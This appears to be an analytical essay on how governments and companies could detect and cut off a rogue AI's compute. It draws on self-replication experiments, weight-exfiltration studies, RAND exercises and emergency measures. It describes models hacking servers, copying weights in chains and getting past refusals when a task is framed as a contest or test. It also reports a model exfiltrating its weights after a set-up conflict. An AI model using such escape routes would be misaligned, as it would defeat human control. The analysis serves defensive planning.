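Chip owners can cut off a rogue AI only after learning that it is running on their hardware. Someone first has to notice that an AI system is acting outside human control, find the chips it runs on, and work out who owns them. The owner then has to cut the power, the network connection or the system's access to the machine. After that, other people have to keep it from starting again on other chips.

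The response time covers everything up to the cut-off. The copying time is how long the system needs to get into another machine, move its weights there and start running. If the response takes longer than the copying, the system may already be running elsewhere when the first machine is cut off.

Barnett and colleagues graded the technical capacities that governments would need to halt dangerous AI work. A high grade means no technical obstacle remains, though governments may not have built the capacity or agreed to use it. The table groups some of these capacities by the step they would serve.

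| Step | Capacity | Readiness in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Outside evaluations of AI models | High |
| Notice | AI systems that audit AI companies' work | Low |
| Find the chips | Tracking of chip shipments | High |
| Find the chips | Location tracking built into chips | Low |
| Identify the owner | Moving AI chips into declared data centers | Medium |
| Cut off | Controls at the data center | High |
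| Cut off | Controls on consumer computers | Low |
| Prevent a return | Security for model weights | Medium |
| Prevent a return | Models that run only on specific hardware | Low |

Governments could therefore act much sooner on large data centers than on consumer machines. The low grade for location tracking is already partly out of date. The idea in the last row would matter a great deal if it worked, because stolen weights would be useless without the right hardware, but it has no working prototype.

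Barnett and colleagues also list emergency measures but do not grade them. Investigators could trace a rogue system to its hardware, for instance through its internet address. Cloud companies, banks and online job platforms could slow its spread by checking that their customers are real people. If the system had reached personal computers or a botnet (a network of hijacked machines), tracing it might be effectively impossible.

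### Tests of self-replication

Researchers have begun to measure how long an AI takes to copy itself. Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, gave AI models access to a closed network containing one vulnerable web server. The model had to find the server's flaw, steal its login details, copy a complete AI system onto it and check that the copy answered questions. The system consisted of the weights, the software that runs them, and the program through which the model issues commands.

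Claude and GPT models could not copy themselves because their weights stay on their developers' servers, so they installed Qwen, a Chinese model with downloadable weights. The Qwen models copied their own weights. The table excludes runs in which the model refused the task.

| Model | Weights copied | Runs that ended with a working copy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Qwen's | 2 of 36 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Qwen's | 6 of 37 (16%) |
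| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen's | 29 of 36 (81%) |
| GPT-5 | Qwen's | 0 of 47 |
| GPT-5.1 | Qwen's | 0 of 85 |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen's | 12 of 36 (33%) |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Its own | 9 of 47 (19%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Its own | 16 of 48 (33%) |

Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.6 are only nine months apart. The samples are small, so the true rate behind a measured 33% could be between about 20% and 50%. Refusals also gave little protection. GPT-5.4 refused in 46 of its 82 runs, but refusals were inconsistent, and the Qwen models often went ahead when the prompt described the task as a hacking contest or a safety test.

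Each copy took 30 to 60 minutes. In a separate trial, the team started Qwen3.6-27B on a rented machine in Canada and then left it alone. It broke into machines in the United States, Finland and India in turn, and each copy launched the next attack. The three copies took 2 hours 41 minutes in total.

The experiment was easier than an attack on the real internet would be. Every target had a single planted flaw, no firewall or intrusion alarm, and a GPU large enough to run the model. The web application exposed its server's login details, which real applications rarely do. The prompt also named the target, so the reported 30 to 60 minutes excludes the time needed to find one. Air and colleagues think the main obstacle outside the laboratory is finding GPU servers that are both reachable and vulnerable.

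The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, has also measured self-replication. According to Air and colleagues, scores on its tests rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. AISI's RepliBench tests the required skills separately, such as obtaining computers and moving weights out of a protected system. On 15 of its 20 groups of tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries, but the benchmark doesn't test whether a model can carry out the tasks in sequence.

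Both sets of tests measure what a model can do when asked. AISI saw no model try to replicate unprompted. In other experiments, models have tried to copy out their weights after researchers set up a conflict. Claude 3 Opus did so in 35% to 80% of trials after training on documents suggesting that its developer would make it comply with harmful requests, compared with 0.5% without those documents. These results suggest that today's systems rarely try to escape, but they are weak evidence about systems trained to pursue long-term goals.

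### In the developer's own data center

A newly trained system that goes rogue starts out on chips its developer controls, which makes most of the sequence easy. The developer knows where the chips are and can disconnect the building within minutes. Compute is excludable, so whoever runs the building can keep the AI off the chips. It is also quantifiable. The job scheduler records how many chips each job uses, and staff can compare this record with the work they approved, as long as the AI does not maintain it.

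The hard step is noticing the rogue AI, because the chips are general-purpose and AI models are supposed to be running on them. One percent of OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025 was about 17,000 H100-equivalents, enough to run about 2,000 copies of a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B. An unauthorised job of that size could be too small to stand out in the company's records.

The developer's time to respond depends on the speed of its connection to the outside. Copying out Llama 3.1 405B's weights would take 11 minutes at 10 gigabits per second, but over nine days if the connection were limited to one megabyte per second. A company with such a limit would still have time to respond if it noticed on the second day, but without one, its response would have to be almost automatic.

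Staff should cut the network before the power, because they can still stop a copy of the AI inside the building an hour later, but they can't call back one that has left. Cutting the electricity from outside also takes time to work, because data centers have batteries and diesel generators, often with fuel for a day or more.

The developer may hesitate because its customers use the same chips and the same model. If one copy misbehaves, the others probably would too, so the company may have to suspend its main product because of an ambiguous alarm. A nuclear plant can lock up a suspicious container of plutonium and keep supplying electricity.

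### On rented machines

A cloud company can shut down a copy of a rogue AI that runs on its computers. Two H100s, enough for the larger Qwen model, cost $5 to $8 an hour. The single A100 that runs the smaller ones costs $1 to $2 an hour, or $720 to $1,440 a month. Unlike a uranium smuggler, who pays only once, the system has to keep paying, so banks and payment companies could help cut it off.

Finding the provider that hosts a rogue AI starts with tracing the AI's actions. The victim of a hacking attempt, for example, sees an internet address, and the provider that owns the address can match it to an account. Sastry and colleagues suggest that if officials can attribute harmful output to a model, they could work with the provider to shut it down immediately. They compare this with illegal websites, whose servers authorities take down even though the operators often stay anonymous. But tracing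 can lead to the wrong computer, because an AI can route its traffic through a hijacked machine elsewhere, where the provider would find only a small relay program.

Five companies own 71% of the world's AI compute, so an agreement among them to cut off a rogue AI would cover most of it. But compute is general-purpose, so a rogue AI's account looks much like a start-up's. The agreement would also leave out the many smaller companies that rent out chips.

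A provider can close an account in minutes, but it first has to believe the complaint. If a complaint arrives in the evening and someone acts on it the next morning, the system has had twelve hours, enough to copy itself at least twelve times in a row at the speed seen in the Air tests. A system that already had accounts with several companies could move faster. The 119 gigabytes of the larger Qwen model would cross a one-gigabit connection in 16 minutes. Providers would have to warn each other within minutes, as banks do about stolen cards, because removing the system from one cloud at a time would only move it to another.

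### On hijacked machines

Sastry and colleagues claim that owners can easily expel hackers after detecting them. Whoever has the chip can unplug it from the network or the power, so the claim holds for a single machine whose owner is paying attention, but it is much less true of a system that copies itself.

Detection alone may take too long. Air and colleagues cite the security firm Mandiant's finding that companies take a median of 10 days to detect an intruder. A self-replicating system leaves traces, such as large file transfers, network scans and unexplained GPU use. But in the tests the agents moved the weights in several ways and set up each copy differently, and large transfers are routine in AI work.

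Epidemiologists have a way to tell whether something spreads or dies out, which is to count how many new cases each case causes. For a copy of an AI system,

new copies per copy = success rate × time until removal / time per attempt.

Suppose each attempt takes an hour and owners remove a copy after 10 days, or 240 hours. At the smaller Qwen model's 33% success rate, each copy makes about 80 more. At 6%, the larger Qwen model's rate on the third machine in a chain, each makes about 14. For copies to average fewer than one new copy each, owners would have to remove them within about 3 hours at the 33% rate and about 17 hours at the 6% rate.

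By the same formula, the population would shrink even with a ten-day response if exposed GPU servers were so scarce that fewer than one attempt in 240 succeeded. Air and colleagues did not test how often a search of the real internet would succeed, but only a small share of servers reachable from the internet have suitable GPUs. That share is likely to grow as more companies install GPUs and capable models get small enough to run on gaming cards.

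Removing the system from every machine is also harder than removing it from one. The computer worm Conficker appeared in November 2008, a month after Microsoft had released a fix for the flaw it used, but it still infected millions of computers. Hundreds of thousands remained infected years later because nobody had repaired them. A family whose gaming computer ran slowly at night would probably not suspect a rogue AI. In some of the Air tests, the agent downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, a public library of models, instead of copying them from the machine it was on. Even if every hijacked computer were seized, a model like that could be downloaded and started again.

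### Sheltered by a state or a company

Excludability gives control to whoever holds the chips, so it works against the defenders if the holder refuses to act. A hosting company might ignore complaints because the customer pays well. A government might find the AI useful, believe it has the AI under control, or suspect that the accusation is a pretext.

Network operators can still cut off a hosting company that ignores complaints. In November 2008, two operators disconnected McColo, a Californian hosting company that served many of the world's spam networks, and spam fell by more than half almost overnight. A few days later McColo briefly got back online through another operator, and one of the spam networks moved its control to servers in Russia before McColo was disconnected again. Within about four months, spam was back at its earlier level.

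A state has its own power stations and networks, so outsiders can only refuse to sell it more chips. The concentrated supply chain makes that refusal easier to enforce, but it would take effect slowly. If 9% of its chips failed each year, a state with no new supplies would still have three-quarters of them after three years. In the meantime, a hundred thousand H100s could run 12,500 copies of Llama 3.1 405B. Satellites might find a site of that size but could miss a smaller one. Remote locks might stop the chips, but only if the makers had built them in.

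The remaining option is sabotage or attack, which states have used against nuclear programs. The Stuxnet computer worm, discovered in 2010, destroyed roughly a thousand Iranian centrifuges, but Iran replaced them and kept enriching uranium. An attack on a data center would do even less lasting damage if the targeted state had stored the AI's weights elsewhere. It would also risk war, so officials would want to be very sure that the AI was there.

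### RAND's Robot Insurgency exercises

Officials might not be sure whether a rogue AI is behind an attack. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of an exercise at RAND, an American research organisation, in which current and former officials and analysts played the president's national security advisers. The exercise opens after a cyberattack on vehicles, drones and utilities has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who did it. A week later in the story, the players learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack and are spreading around the world.

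The players' advice depended almost entirely on whom they blamed. If China had launched the attack, they saw it as an act of war and wanted to prepare for a move against Taiwan. If a rogue AI had launched it, they wanted to work with China at once to lock down networks. They could not do both. The designers chose the one-week delay for the story, but if an AI takes an hour to copy itself, a week is long enough for 168 rounds of copying, so a government that waited to be certain who was responsible could act far too late.

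Some measures, such as isolating data centers that might be compromised and strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure, made sense whoever was responsible. But the players did not know which systems to unplug first, and they thought the government had little ability to shut down machines that private companies, some of them foreign, had built and installed. Private companies also had most of the expertise on AI, and officials would depend on network owners for information about what the AI was doing. The players wanted a written plan, communications that an AI could not have compromised, and a back channel to Beijing.

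These are opinions from people reacting to a scenario that assumed the AI had already spread widely, so they are not evidence of whether an AI could do that. They are better evidence about preparation, since some participants had held the jobs that would matter in such a crisis.

### Electromagnetic pulse, internet shutdown and hunter AI

RAND has also studied what a government could do if the AI had already spread around the world. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) considers measures that the United States might take alone, at short notice and with worldwide effect, against a system assumed to threaten human well-being and the survival of the government. It leaves out local measures such as cutting power to a data center, which Vermeer thinks would be better wherever people can identify the target.

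The most destructive option is to detonate nuclear weapons high above the ground, which would send out an electromagnetic pulse and induce high voltages in wires below. The peak field is about 50,000 volts per metre, so a wire one centimetre long picks up

50,000 × 0.01 = 500 volts,

which can destroy small components. But a windowless building with metal siding weakens the field tenfold, and large computing facilities may have shielding of this kind. The pulse might do more harm to the power grid than to the chips.

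Each weapon would produce a field near its peak strength over only about 100,000 square kilometres. Covering a tenth of the world's land, or 15 million square kilometres, would take about 150 weapons, with pauses of unknown length between them for the atmosphere to recover. Vermeer writes that for the plan to work, the pulses would have to disable enough electronics, the United States would need enough suitable weapons, the damage would have to hurt the AI more than the people fighting it, and other nuclear powers would have to hold back from retaliating. He considers it extremely unlikely that all of these conditions would hold.

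Shutting down the internet would stop the AI from spreading without destroying hardware. Networks announce to each other which addresses they can reach, and if all the largest networks withdrew those announcements, most of the internet would become unreachable. However, many of the companies that run these networks are outside the United States. It would be easier to arrange a shutdown of the root servers of the system that turns website names into numerical addresses, because nine of the twelve organisations that run them are American and the rest are in allied countries. Lookups would mostly fail after about a day, once stored copies of the records expired, but an AI could still use numerical addresses directly.

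Governments could also disconnect the physical links. Disabling the 10 to 20 busiest exchange points, where networks meet, and key groups of undersea cables would probably disrupt most traffic, though more than a thousand exchanges would remain, along with satellites and private lines. Any of these methods would severely damage finance, transport and public safety. At best they would contain the AI, because every copy would still have the chips it was running on, and people would have to find those copies without using the internet.

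Vermeer finds AI tools more promising, though speculative. One proposal is a self-copying program that fills computers with useless calculations, leaving the rogue AI nothing to run on. It would also deny those machines to their owners. Another is a "hunter/killer" AI that finds and deletes copies of the rogue system. Giving it enough freedom to win might let it escape its controllers' control, but restricting it tightly might make it lose. It would also need the network to reach its targets, so an internet shutdown would have to come afterwards.

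Vermeer concludes that existing tools probably would not reliably stop a rogue AI that had spread worldwide. That conclusion covers only the worst case, with the United States acting without allies. It still implies that compute has to be cut off early, with partners who have agreed beforehand on what each will do.

### Whether a shortage of chips would still matter

A rogue AI that evaded all these measures would still be short of compute. If it hijacked a thousand servers with eight H100s each, it would have 8,000 chips, out of a projected world stock of about 50 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026. Defenders who set aside 1% of that stock would have more than 60 times as much compute. Vermeer points to this advantage, contrasting a hunter AI that runs in dedicated data centers with a rogue AI that has to gather compute from scattered devices and fight their defences.

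The shortage would also make it hard for the system to improve. A single cluster of 8,000 H100s at 30% utilization could perform 10^25 FLOP in about seven weeks. The same chips spread over a thousand sites with ordinary internet connections would probably take much longer, and any chip used for training could not run copies at the same time. A rogue AI might even lose most of its compute by leaving its developer, since 1% of a large company's chips is more than twice what these servers hold.

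The contrary argument is that a system able to escape would already have the compute it needed. It would have no reason to leave before it had other machines to run on, so by the time anyone noticed, it would be running on several that nobody had linked to it. Some harms also need very little compute, and the number of chips needed will keep falling as developers make smaller models more capable.

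Part of the disagreement is about whether an escaped AI could run the abilities that matter on the hardware it could get. Air and colleagues note that the most capable models may need specialised equipment, so an escaping system might have to leave as a smaller, weaker version of itself. Their results suggest that a small model can still copy itself, because Qwen3.6-27B matched GPT-5.4 at this while running on a single A100. They did not test whether a model that small could run a long campaign against people looking for it.

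How much cutting off compute helps also depends on the kind of harm. As with stolen models, it would help most against projects that need many copies working for a long time. Even a partial cutoff helps there, since removing half the copies roughly halves the work. Against a single short task, a cutoff helps only if it happens before the task is finished, which in most cases means before the weights leave the developer's building.
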